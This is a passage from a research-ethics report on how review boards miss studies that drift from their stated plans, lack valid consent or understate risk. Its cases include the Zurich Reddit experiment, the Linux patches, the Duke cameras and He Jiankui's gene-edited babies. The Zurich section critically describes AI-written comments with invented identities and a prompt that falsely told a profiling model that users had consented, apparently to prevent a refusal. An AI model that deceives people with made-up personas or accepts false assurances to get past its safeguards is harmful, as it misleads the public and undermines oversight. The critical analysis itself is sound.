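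The United States government holds that some research could cause so much harm that its benefits clearly do not outweigh its risks, and that nobody should do it under any circumstances. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) argued that such work can endanger American lives and called preventing the most dangerous research a collective responsibility. In response to criticism that the policy reduces preparedness, officials say that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products and that ASPR does not intend it to impede basic or applied research.

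That assurance is weaker than an exemption. Under a footnote to the definition, a project's contribution to medical countermeasures must be weighed against its possible harm to society, but the footnote doesn't include a method or specify who makes the final decision. A cautious university may drop the cattle-virus study rather than defend it, especially with five years of funding at stake. An investigator who is sure her drug will save herds may convince herself the risk is too small to mention.

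### How much of the system exists

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to establish the ITPRB and 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to institutions. By early December, agencies appeared to have publicly announced neither, though they may have done some of the work without publicizing it. The policy is also inconsistent about the deadline for guidance, since another passage allows 180 days, until January 16, 2027, for each agency's own version.

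January 16 is also the deadline for institutions to have an IRE and a DGOF contact, so some may have to set up their committees before they know which standards to apply. It is also unclear which institutions need an IRE. The policy's implementation section requires one wherever there is any federal life sciences funding, while an earlier section requires one only at institutions that propose or support federally funded research with the potential for DGOF.

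Meanwhile, the suspension under the executive order continues. NIH told grantees in a July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects already flagged as potential DGOF research would stay paused until the guidance and the review body were in place.

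## When the study differs from its stated purpose or method

All of these reviews start from the applicant's statement of what she wants to find out and how. It largely determines whether a committee looks at the project and how closely, and it sets the limits of any approval. Approval for a twenty-minute chat about colds does not cover a chat about chemotherapy, even if the same team runs it on the same website.

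The description may be false when the researcher files it, or become false later because she changes the study without filing an amendment. If the psychologist in the invented chat study always meant her assistant to pose as a nurse, her application was false from the start. If the assistant thought of it in the third week, the application was true when filed, and her fault was continuing without asking the board. Participants meet the same fake nurse in both cases, but the board needs different methods to detect the problem. Before approval, it could compare the application with the assistants' script. A change made in the third week will go unnoticed unless someone reviews the study again.

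Real cases are harder to sort, because outsiders seldom know when a team changed its plans.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards the successful commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in these debates as if people had written them. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission.

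The Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) describes it as one of four studies in a project on "the potential of artificial intelligence to reduce polarization in value-based political discourse". A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025), a Washington Post reporter, that the study would use chatbots "in online forums and subreddits" (forums on Reddit). So the committee knew that chatbots would interact with members of the public, and roughly where.

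The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university later passed this advice on to 404 Media, which reported it in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The advice to follow the forum's rules came close to a refusal, because the forum bans undisclosed AI comments and the researchers believed that disclosure would make the experiment unfeasible. An IRB could have withheld approval until they resolved the conflict, but the Zurich committee could only make recommendations. The researchers went ahead without telling the moderators or the users. They wrote in their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), that the university's ethics committee had approved the study.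 That sentence gives no sign that the committee had asked for changes, or that the team had ignored at least one of them.

The draft describes three versions of the experiment. In the generic version, the AI models received only the text of the post. In the personalized version, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third version used a model that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on comments that had earned deltas.

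Notebookcheck's *CMV subreddit infiltrated by bots for an unethical university experiment* reported that the forum's moderators accused the researchers of switching from the value-based arguments the committee had authorized to personalized and fine-tuned ones without its approval. The university does not appear to have published the application, so the accusation remains unconfirmed, though the draft gives it some support. The project's title referred to polarization and values, but none of the three versions was built around values, and the researchers measured how often the AI changed someone's mind, not whether anyone became less polarized.

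The switch to personalized arguments would have mattered to a reviewer because it changed the risks. Personalizing an argument requires profiling a stranger who has not agreed to it, which raises questions of privacy and data protection that an argument from shared values avoids because it draws only on the post.

Profiling also gained the researchers very little. Personalized comments earned a delta 18 percent of the time and generic ones 17 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. The rate was 9 percent for the fine-tuned model and 3 percent for the human baseline. Nobody could have known this in advance, but if the team had submitted an amendment, the committee could have asked it to test generic comments first and request profiling only if it needed more.

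#### What the accounts claimed to be

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes one account that posed as a man who had survived statutory rape at 15, another that commented "as a Black man" on Black Lives Matter, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 percent of the comments included a claim to some personal identity and 65 percent appealed to first-hand experience. The researchers wrote that one of them had read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was not harmful or unethical, which would mean that someone on the team approved the statutory rape story.

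The personas were part of the plan. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes from a document, found by Raphael Wimmer, that contains the planned prompts, or written instructions for the AI models. The prompt ruled out lying about facts and real events but allowed the model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". Samia Hurst, the bioethicist, told Horizons that she might not have foreseen the fake therapist and the fake abuse victim, but reading that line would have shown her that the model could invent such personas. The prompts may not have existed in April 2024, but the committee could have asked to see them before the first comment went out.

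Willison also pointed out that the personas weaken the science. The human commenters in the baseline presumably stuck mostly to their own lives, while the AI could invent whichever life suited the argument. The results may show only that people who make up stories win more debates than people who don't. The undisclosed personas therefore made the study less valuable as well as riskier.

In another prompt, the researchers told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data" and that it should not worry about ethics or privacy. None of the users had consented. The researchers have not explained the statement, but it was probably meant to prevent a refusal, since AI developers train many models to decline intrusive requests about private individuals. An ethics committee might receive a similar false assurance, but the model had no means of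 checking it. A reviewer who had asked for the prompts would have found the statement in the second or third line and could have asked to see the consent forms.

#### The defense and the aftermath

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. The team apologized for breaking the ban on AI comments but argued the subject was important enough to justify doing so. In a reply quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they called the study controlled and low-risk and said its benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

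The researchers' best argument was that most earlier experiments used paid volunteers who knew they were being watched, and who may not respond as they would in an ordinary argument. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the moderators answered that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum without experimenting on anybody. That answer is incomplete, since a test on a downloaded copy cannot show whether a live poster would have changed their mind. But the researchers never showed why they could not ask the moderators, who had helped with other studies, and they probably did not ask because the moderators would have said no.

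The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but initially told the moderators that the project had yielded important insights, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Within days of the public disclosure, Reddit announced formal legal demands and the researchers decided not to publish. The faculty committee promised a stricter process, in which it would coordinate with online communities before researchers experimented on them.

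The university then distanced itself from the study, telling Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, and that no Zurich researchers or students were working on it at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning. The committee's opinion also stayed in use after the researcher's job had ended, a weakness that other institutions probably share. If opinions expired when the lead researcher left, unless a new institution took over the study, someone would have had to review the plan again about two months before the first comment was posted.

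Confusion over who was responsible also delayed outside scrutiny. In mid-2025 the Zurich data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation, because her office did not know whether to investigate the university or individuals. The university's internal inquiry was still open then, and the university does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. Reddit has not announced the outcome of its demands.

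On the public evidence, the Zurich case looks more like a change of method after review than a false application, since the committee knew about the bots and about Reddit. The committee also had no routine for checking whether the researchers had followed its advice. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes a wider mismatch between social media experiments and the bodies that oversee them, because such experiments now also fall under platform policies, contracts, privacy law and new AI legislation. An ethics committee may have no member who knows all of these, but the Zurich committee could still have read the forum's public rules.

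### Flawed patches for Linux

The Zurich committee saw the plan before the experiment began, but the University of Minnesota's IRB heard about a different experiment only after it was over.

Linux is a free operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Thousands of people contribute changes, called patches, which maintainers check before accepting. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, sent the maintainers a few patches under false names. Each appeared to fix a small fault but would have introduced a security weakness. The researchers wanted to know whether the maintainers would notice, and they described the results in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits*.

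Wu and Lu had not applied to the IRB first. In a clarification published in December 2020, after other computer scientists had complained, they wrote that they had not thought of the project as research on people, because they were studying how a community handles patches, not how individuals behave, and collected no personal information. When they did go to the IRB, it agreed and gave them a letter saying that the project was not human research. They also wrote that they had warned the maintainers before anyone could merge a flawed patch.

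The argument about individuals has some merit, because a study of a procedure may gather no information about any particular person, but this procedure consisted of people reading emails, and the researchers had deceived those people to see what they would do. The deception would have been obvious if the description had begun with the maintainers, but it began with the patching process, which made the study look like software testing. By the time the board reviewed the study, it could no longer ask for a safer design, such as getting permission from a few senior figures in the Linux project who would keep the secret.

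The dispute grew in April 2021, when another Minnesota researcher submitted poor-quality patches and a leading maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, suspected a further experiment. He banned contributions from the university, and volunteers rechecked more than 400 of its earlier patches, nearly all of which had been sent in good faith. Wu and Lu apologized and withdrew their paper. They said they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. The Zurich team gave the same reason for its secrecy.

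Whether a study involves human subjects can depend on small choices of wording, even when nobody is hiding anything. Jaidka and Ahmed treated their analysis of the Zurich comments as exempt from IRB review because the posts were public, came from software and did not identify anyone. That seems right for a study that contacts nobody, but they found that 46 percent of the comments referred to characteristics of people or groups, sometimes those of the real user receiving the reply. A reviewer would therefore have had reason to look at the data before agreeing to the exemption.

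### Pedestrians at Duke University

For 85 minutes in March 2014, computer scientists at Duke University used eight cameras to record people walking across the campus. They wanted to improve software that follows a person from one camera to the next. The resulting dataset, DukeMTMC, included footage of more than 2,000 people, and the team put it online in 2016 for anyone to download.

The study had IRB approval, but Duke told its student newspaper, *The Chronicle*, in June 2019 that the board had approved recording in a defined indoor space, with the data available on request. The team had filmed outdoors and published the footage without those protections. Carlo Tomasi, the professor who led the project, apologized and took responsibility in the same newspaper.

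Both changes were large for the people in the footage, though they probably seemed small to computer scientists. An outdoor walkway gives a tracking program a harder and more realistic test, and their field normally values open data. But someone entering a marked room can read the sign and turn back, while someone crossing the campus to a lecture has less choice. After the public release, the artist and researcher Adam Harvey found that the dataset had been used in work by Chinese surveillance companies and a Chinese military university. The Duke team had no such purpose, but under the approved plan researchers would have had to ask for the data, and the team could have refused them.

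The university took the DukeMTMC dataset down in 2019, five years after the recording. Kenny Peng and colleagues (2021) found in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* that copies and modified versions of withdrawn datasets, including DukeMTMC, kept circulating and that researchers kept publishing papers that used them.

Both departures from the protocol were publicly visible. The team's 2016 paper included pictures from the cameras that plainly showed the outdoors, and the download page was open to anyone. A board member who compared the paper with the protocol would have seen both departures within minutes, but nobody had the job of making that comparison.

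### One approval number in Marseille

Researchers can also cite an approval for studies that the committee never considered. Fabrice Frank and colleagues (2023), in *Raising Concerns on Questionable Ethics Approvals*, examined 456 studies from the Institut Hospitalo-Universitaire Méditerranée Infection, a hospital research institute in Marseille then best known for promoting hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment. Of these, 248 cited the same approval number, 09-022, although their participants, samples and countries differed. Another 39 involved people but gave no approval number.

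The approval number refers to a committee opinion from 2009. The application reviewed that year cannot have described every study that later carried the number, since some took place a decade later and on another continent. The application itself may have been accurate. The misstatement came later, when researchers told journals that an old approval covered new work.

Didier Raoult, who led the institute, has maintained that much of this research concerned bacteria or leftover samples and did not need the approval that French law requires for research on people. This may be true of some of the papers, but it does not explain why they cited an approval written for something else. An editor who saw the approval number would have assumed that a committee had considered the submitted study.

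Each paper looked normal by itself. An editor who asked for an approval number received one, and only a reader who compared the papers could see the same number recurring. In December 2022, the journal publisher PLOS attached formal expressions of concern to nearly 50 articles by the institute's researchers. A committee could check its own approvals the same way, with a simple search for its reference numbers in published papers.

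### An exemption in Pittsburgh

The University of Pittsburgh exempted Gerald Schatten's part in a stem cell project with Hwang Woo-suk, a celebrated scientist at Seoul National University. The eggs and the women who provided them were in South Korea. Under American rules, a scientist who works only with cells or data that he cannot trace to a donor may need little or no IRB review. An exemption can therefore be correct for the work at the applicant's own university and still leave out the part of the project that puts people at risk.

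Schatten was the senior author of the 2005 *Science* paper in which Hwang's team reported stem cell lines matched to individual patients. Investigators at Seoul National University concluded in January 2006 that the cell lines did not exist and the data were fabricated. Some of the eggs in Hwang's research had come from junior members of the laboratory, who were in a weak position to refuse. A Pittsburgh panel found no sign that Schatten took part in the fabrication, but criticized him for putting his name to the paper without adequately checking the work.

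An IRB could have noticed that a senior author was claiming credit for a whole project while asking for review of only a small part. It could also have requested the Korean committee's approval and the egg donors' consent form, although no IRB could have detected invented cell lines from an application.

### How often studies drift

These cases became public because someone complained or investigated. The best rough estimates of how common unreported changes are come from clinical trials, where researchers have compared the protocols in ethics committees' files with the published papers.

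In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), An-Wen Chan and colleagues compared the protocols and publications of 102 trials that committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg, Denmark, had approved in 1994 and 1995. A trial's primary outcome is the main result it sets out to measure, such as deaths within a year. In 62 percent of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome between protocol and publication. Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of those who replied, 86 percent said no, although the protocols and papers showed that they had.

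A companion study of 48 Canadian trials, also from 2004, found differences in primary outcomes in 40 percent. A 2013 review by Kerry Dwan and colleagues reported a range of 40 to 62 percent across studies. More recent trials show no clear improvement. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their protocols or public registry entries and found that 58 had errors serious enough to justify a letter to the journal.

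These figures measure how often researchers depart from their plans in what they report. They don't measure changes in what researchers do to participants, such as a psychologist adding a nurse to a script. A team that measures pain as planned and then publishes only the results on sleep has misled its readers, but its patients received the treatment that the committee approved. Still, the figures make it unwise to treat the approved protocol as a reliable record of the finished study, even in clinical trials, which have more outside monitoring than most research. The 86 percent is also a warning that asking researchers in general terms whether anything has changed will miss many changes that comparing two documents would reveal.

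### Signs and questions for a reviewer

One sign of a mismatch is that the procedures don't serve the stated purpose. The Zurich project was supposed to be about reducing polarization, but the experiment didn't measure polarization. Another sign is that the application leaves out materials or equipment that participants will encounter. The board should see the full text of any script or prompt and the position of any camera, because a summary leaves out what the applicant thinks is unimportant.

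A reviewer should also be suspicious of data that are older than the application and of a long gap between approval and launch, especially if the lead researcher has changed jobs. Reviewers can compare the protocol with how researchers describe their work to other audiences. The Zurich team registered its plan publicly, the Duke team published photographs, and the Marseille researchers printed their approval number in every paper.

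General questions invite general reassurance, so the questions in the table ask for a document or a fact that someone could later check.

| Case | When the committee was involved | Question that would have exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich, Reddit | Before the study, with no follow-up | What exact instructions will the AI models receive, and have the moderators agreed in writing? |
| Minnesota, Linux | After the experiment | Who will read the patches, and what will they wrongly believe about them? |
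| Duke, cameras | Before the recording | Where did each camera stand, and who can download the footage today? |
| Marseille, approval 09-022 | In 2009, years before many of the studies | Which passage of the approved protocol describes these participants and samples? |
| Pittsburgh, stem cells | For the American part of the project | Who obtains the eggs, from whom, and which committee approved that? |

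## When consent is claimed but was missing or uninformed

The Pittsburgh board could have asked for the egg donors' consent form, but it would probably have received a blank one. A board normally approves the wording of a consent form before anyone signs it. Members rarely see the signed copies, and they almost never hear the conversation where a researcher explains the study. Their approval relies on the researchers' promise to give the approved form to participants and explain it honestly.

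In 2008 a researcher from Tufts University in Massachusetts fed schoolchildren in Hunan, China, Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to supply vitamin A. According to *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, neither the children nor their guardians gave informed consent. Chinese officials who investigated in 2012 found that the parents had signed a consent form, but the team had given them only its last page, which did not mention Golden Rice. A board member could not have discovered this by reading the complete form.

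### How consent fails

Researchers may never ask for consent, or may obtain it for one purpose and then do something else. They may pressure people to agree, or leave out facts that would have changed their answer. The table shows what these faults would look like in the invented chat study, in which a psychologist plants two assistants among the volunteers.

| Fault | How it could happen in the chat study | What her records would show |
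|---|---|---|
| No consent | A faulty link takes some people straight into the chat, past the consent page | Missing clicks |
| Consent to something else | She gives the chat logs to a company that trains sales software | A click for everyone |
| Consent under pressure | She recruits students whose work she grades | A click for everyone |
| Consent without important facts | She leaves out that people in her pilot left the chat angry | A click for everyone |

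Complete records therefore prove little. A board that checks only for signatures will catch the faulty link and miss everything else in the table.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes his team had edited when they were embryos. The team had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter human cells. The National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019) reports that investigators from Guangdong province found he had recruited eight couples, each with a man who had HIV and a woman who did not. Two of the women became pregnant and had three babies between them.

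The team began the women's consent form, *Informed Consent*, by describing the study as "an AIDS vaccine development project", though there was no vaccine. Shaw (2020), in *The Consent Form in the Chinese CRISPR Study*, objects that the team explained the gene editing only in jargon that most participants would not understand. The words "gene editing" appear on the first page, so the couples may have understood that the team would alter their embryos. But the team did not disclose in the form that theirs would be the first children born from edited embryos, or that people without a working CCR5 gene face higher risks from West Nile virus and flu. The team named unintended changes to the child's DNA as the main risk of editing and then disclaimed responsibility for them.

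The conversation may not have done much to help the couples understand the gene editing. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Untold Story of the ‘Circle of Trust’* describes a meeting at which He Jiankui warned couples about "some serious things that might be scary", but he was referring to ordinary in vitro fertilization, not to the editing.

The couples were also under pressure. The team offered to pay up to 280,000 yuan per couple for IVF and related costs, and Shaw points out that many couples could not have afforded the treatment themselves. Once the team had implanted an embryo, a couple who left before the baby was 28 days old had to repay everything, unless their reason was one of the exceptions. If they did not pay within ten days, they owed another 100,000 yuan. The couples also could not discuss the project without permission. Any board member who read the whole blank form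 would have seen that the repayment terms contradicted the statement each volunteer signed at the end, which said she could withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

The ethics application was more honest than the consent form. Shaw found that it stated the team's plan to edit embryos and did not mention a vaccine, a mismatch he calls "a clear warning sign". Ethics committees routinely compare an application with the consent form, but probably no committee did so here. The application contains a statement of approval dated March 7, 2017, which He Jiankui attributed to the ethics committee of a Shenzhen hospital. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* reports that the hospital denied reviewing the study and said the signatures were forged. The Guangdong investigators also concluded that He Jiankui had arranged for ethics documents to be forged and had substituted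 healthy people's blood test results for those of the volunteers. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*, a court later found that he had fabricated information so that doctors unknowingly implanted edited embryos.

A clinic or journal could have exposed the forged approval by phoning the hospital's committee. A call to the university might also have shown that the consent form misstated the study's funding. The form named the university as the source, but the investigators found that He Jiankui had raised the money himself.

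His attempt to publish brought the work to light. *Nature* requires authors to register a clinical trial before they submit a paper, so on November 8, 2018, long after the trial began, he posted its details in a Chinese public registry. Antonio Regalado, a reporter, found the documents and revealed the project on November 25 in MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018). The registry then rejected the trial because of gaps in the consent process and research design, and questions about funding, according to Sixth Tone's *Scientist Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment*. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020), in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, note that many people around the world had heard about the experiment in some form before the news broke.

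In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practicing medicine illegally. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that he pleaded guilty and that two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The court mentioned the forged ethics documents but did not convict him of a separate offense for deceiving reviewers or participants.

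### The Havasupai blood samples

He Jiankui misdescribed his project from the first line of the consent form. Researchers at Arizona State University used a consent form so broad that people can still dispute what it covered.

The Havasupai are a small tribe in the Grand Canyon with high rates of diabetes. In May 1990 their tribal council authorized the university to study whether the disease had a genetic cause. According to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*, the purpose given on the form for members was to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but the researchers spoke only of diabetes. They found no genetic link. Over the following years, they and others used members' blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration.

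The university's IRB had approved research on both diabetes and schizophrenia, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*. The board therefore knew about the schizophrenia research, which participants say nobody made clear to them. The broad wording "behavioral/medical disorders" arguably covered schizophrenia, but it did not cover the migration research, because a people's origin is not a disorder. The migration research also caused harm that a list of medical risks would not have included. In *The Ethics of Our Inquiry*, the Stanford law professor Hank Greely explains that the Havasupai knew their ancestors had always lived in the canyon, while scientists were using the tribe's DNA to argue for origins in Asia.

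Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out by chance at a dissertation presentation at the university in 2003. *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (AI/AN stands for American Indian and Alaska Native) reports that there were about 400 participants and that all of them signed the form. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* counts about 230 and says the researchers obtained no written informed consent. A board could have settled whether participants gave written consent by inspecting even a few signed forms in 1990.

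The tribe sued in 2004. In April 2010 the Arizona Board of Regents, which governs the university, settled by paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the samples. Because the case never reached a verdict, no court decided how far a broadly worded consent extends. The regents later adopted a policy requiring their universities to consult tribes about research that affects them. The 2017 revision of the Common Rule requires researchers who collect identifiable samples to tell people whether someone may remove the identifying details and reuse the samples without asking again.

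That warning helps only people who notice it and understand what might follow. Research on samples that nobody can trace to a donor may need no IRB review, as in Pittsburgh, but *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* cautions that it can still stigmatize a group. The paper would still have named the Havasupai even if Tilousi's name had been removed from the blood sample.

### Missing consent in published papers

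Tilousi happened to be in the right room. Other outsiders have found problems with consent by reading large numbers of papers.

*Compliance with ethical standards in the reporting of donor sources* (Rogers, Robertson and colleagues, 2019) examined 445 studies of people who had received a heart, liver or lung transplant in mainland China. The transplant researchers reported ethics board approval in 324 of the studies (73 percent), but organ donors' consent in only six (about 1 percent). In 412 studies, they did not state whether the organs came from executed prisoners.

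A study of liver transplant patients could easily have ethics approval but no evidence of donor consent, because the committee looks at what happens to the patients. The donors are dead, and the American definition of a human subject covers only living people. The committee may have reviewed the patients' treatment correctly without anyone asking where the livers came from.

Failure to report consent does not prove that it was missing, but *Human rights violations in organ procurement practice in China* estimates that prisoners were the source of more than 90 percent of the organs transplanted in the country before 2010. Rogers and colleagues also found 19 papers whose authors claimed that no prisoners' organs were used, although the papers covered 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor program. An editor who knew when the program began could have challenged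 these claims without seeing hospital records.

One *Retraction* (2019) in *PLOS ONE* reported that authors at a hospital in Guangzhou, when questioned, said most of the organs came from executed prisoners and supplied no proof of ethics approval. In another *Retraction* (2019), the authors supplied a letter from an ethics committee but no donor consent forms. Such a letter does not prove to a journal that the donors consented.

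Many authors never replied. By October 2025 journals had retracted only 44 of the 445 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025). Rogers and colleagues had called for retractions but had not contacted the journals. A campaign group volunteer emailed each journal in late 2024 and 2025, which Rogers thinks may explain a recent rise in retractions. Another journal retracted a paper in July 2026 after the authors and their hospital ignored repeated requests for details about the donors.

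Yves Moreau, a bioinformatician at the University of Leuven, has done similar work on forensic genetics, the use of DNA to identify people in police and court cases. He looks for papers on Tibetans, Uyghurs and other Chinese minorities, some of which have authors who work for the police. In March 2021 he raised concerns with the journal *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, and in February 2024 it retracted 18 papers. In one, researchers analyzed blood from 120 Tibetans in Lhasa and reported that everyone had given written consent and that a university committee had approved the work. The journal found that the consent documents did not match the research and were not detailed enough to resolve its concerns.

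Police laboratories are natural partners for forensic genetics research in any country, and good data on a minority's DNA can help prevent false matches in court. But a Tibetan or Uyghur may not feel able to refuse a police officer who asks for blood. Even a complete set of signed consent forms would not show that people felt free to refuse, so a reviewer needs to know who asked for the samples and what would have happened to someone who said no.

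### When researchers have reason to deceive

The Arizona researchers could have told people the truth and still run their studies on those who agreed. But for some questions, telling participants the truth ruins the experiment. A psychologist studying how people react when a stranger provokes them cannot easily warn them that the provocation is fake, and having strangers really harm each other would be worse than deceiving them.

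In *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, Wendler (1996) discusses an experiment by Don Cherek that deceived its participants. They collected points on a computer and believed that an opponent sometimes stole some. There was no opponent, and Cherek measured aggression by how often participants chose to steal points back. Wendler notes that a member of the research team could have played the opponent from a second computer. The experiment would then have needed more participants and might have given weaker results. Whether those drawbacks outweigh the benefit depends on how much harm the deception does, which is hard to measure.

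Michael Fleming tried to measure the harm of deceiving participants. He hid questions about alcohol in a general health survey, because heavy drinkers often give misleading answers when asked directly. When he later told participants what he had done, a third were upset, but two-thirds of those said they would take part in such research again, and Fleming concluded that the method was acceptable. Wendler points to the other one in nine participants, who were upset enough to refuse. He also suspects that such surveys, which can be done only after everyone has been deceived, underestimate the harm, because people dislike thinking of themselves as victims.

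The usual limit on deception in research is that it must not hide anything that would change a person's decision to take part. Wendler extends this limit to moral and religious objections as well as physical risks. Under his standard, researchers could probably hide that an opponent in a computer game is fake, but they could not hide from Havasupai participants that a study concerns their people's origins, since some members objected to the question itself.

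People can also agree in advance to being misled. Oregon State University offers consent-form wording that tells participants researchers have, for scientific reasons, left out some information about the question they are testing. In a 2010 experiment on placebos for pain, the psychologists Andrea Martin and Joel Katz found that the placebo worked about as well on people who had been warned of deception as on people who had not. This is only one result, and a warning might distort the results more in a study of persuasion. Still, a board can reasonably ask an applicant to test the warning in a pilot before concluding that it would make the study's results unusable.

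### What debriefing can repair

Debriefing people after a study can correct a false belief, but by then they can no longer choose whether to take part. An honest explanation after the births would have come too late for the couples in Shenzhen to make that choice.

False beliefs can survive a debriefing. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them made-up scores. Even after the students were told that the scores were fake, those who had received high scores rated their own ability higher than those who had received low ones did. A longer debriefing, which explained how first impressions can outlast the evidence for them, removed most of the effect. Oregon State University accordingly separates debriefing from "dehoaxing", which means convincing people that they really were deceived, with a demonstration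 if necessary. The psychologist's plan to put the right answers on a second web page may not be enough for someone who has just spent twenty minutes hearing that antibiotics cure colds.

Debriefing can do more harm than the deception did, for example if it tells a student that researchers chose him because of earlier bad behavior. Oregon State University allows its board to waive debriefing in such cases. A board should be wary of this reason for a waiver, because a researcher who would rather not face the participants could also give it.

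### What a community's representatives can repair

Representatives can object before anything happens and may know about harms that no outsider would think of. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that the rule of asking a community's authority began with rural communities. Online forums now have similar rules. In 2024, a British team published a paper based on posts from r/schizophrenia, a Reddit forum whose moderators must approve all research. The researchers had ethics approval but never contacted the moderators, and they retracted the paper after complaints, as Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* recounts. The community had already stated its terms, and the team could have met them with one message, though there was a reasonable case against retraction because the posts were public and the team had made them anonymous. The Zurich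 team, which studied another Reddit forum, also didn't seek its moderators' approval.

The moderators later polled the forum's users, who chose to keep the rule. The moderators also introduced a tag for opting out of research, which nobody used. Moderators are volunteers whom most users never chose, so checks like these give their permission more weight.

A representative's permission cannot replace each person's own consent, and its value depends on how accurately the research was described. The Havasupai council agreed to diabetes research, but its agreement did not prevent the other studies. Written guidelines may not prevent such studies either. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities* assessed 38 sets of guidelines and found that some were vague about reusing data and suggested obtaining broad consent for "future research". When the authority giving permission is also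 the source of the pressure, as with police in Tibet, its agreement offers no protection.

### Checks on consent

A board can ask for a random sample of signed forms instead of relying on the blank one, and it should choose the sample itself from a list of participants. If one in ten forms is missing, a sample of 20 has nearly a 90 percent chance of including at least one missing form. Members should check that each person signed the approved version, that every page is there and that the date comes before the first procedure. In Hunan, this check would have revealed the single-page forms within minutes.

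A review board can learn things by observing a consent meeting that it can't learn from the forms. A board member at the meeting in Shenzhen could have heard how much time He Jiankui spent on the editing and how much on ordinary IVF. Researchers will be more careful when someone is watching, so the board should visit with little notice or, if participants agree, ask for recordings of several sessions and pick one to review.

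Interviews are the best test of whether participants understand a study. Someone from outside the research team can ask a few participants what the study is for, what could go wrong and what would happen if they left. If a woman in Shenzhen had answered "an AIDS vaccine" and "we would have to pay the money back", the interviewer would have had good reason to stop the trial. The board should forbid any confidentiality clause that keeps participants from talking to it. Interviews are of little use when participants fear whoever recruited them, and in that case it is safer to refuse the study.

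When a study uses existing samples or data, the board should trace them back to the people they came from. The applicant should supply the original consent form, the collector's name, the collection date and any conditions a community set. The board can then confirm these details with the collector, and confirm any earlier approval with the committee said to have given it. If nobody can say where a sample came from, the board has no basis for finding that its donor agreed.

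## When the risk is understated or left out

In a consent form, participants read about the risks that the researcher wrote down, and the board works from much the same list. If an application gives the chance of a serious injury as 1 in 1,000, board members seldom have their own figure to compare it with.

### How a board weighs risk

A board must judge how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and who would suffer it, then weigh the harms against the expected benefits to participants and science. The Common Rule requires the risks to be reasonable in relation to the benefits but gives no formula, so members mostly decide by debate. They are supposed to count only the risks that the research adds. If patients would take the same drug anyway, its ordinary side effects do not count against the study, but the added risks of a higher dose or an extra scan do.

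The applicant supplies nearly all of this information. She may base her estimate of a harm's likelihood on experiments she has not published. The harm's severity depends partly on how quickly her team would notice a problem, and who bears it depends on whom she enrolls. The expected benefit is her own forecast for an idea she may have worked on for years.

Pathogen research is even harder to weigh, because the people at risk may live on another continent and never hear of the study. Serious escapes are too rare for anyone to calculate a reliable rate for a particular experiment, and GAO found that the benefits are disputed.

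### How one probability changes the decision

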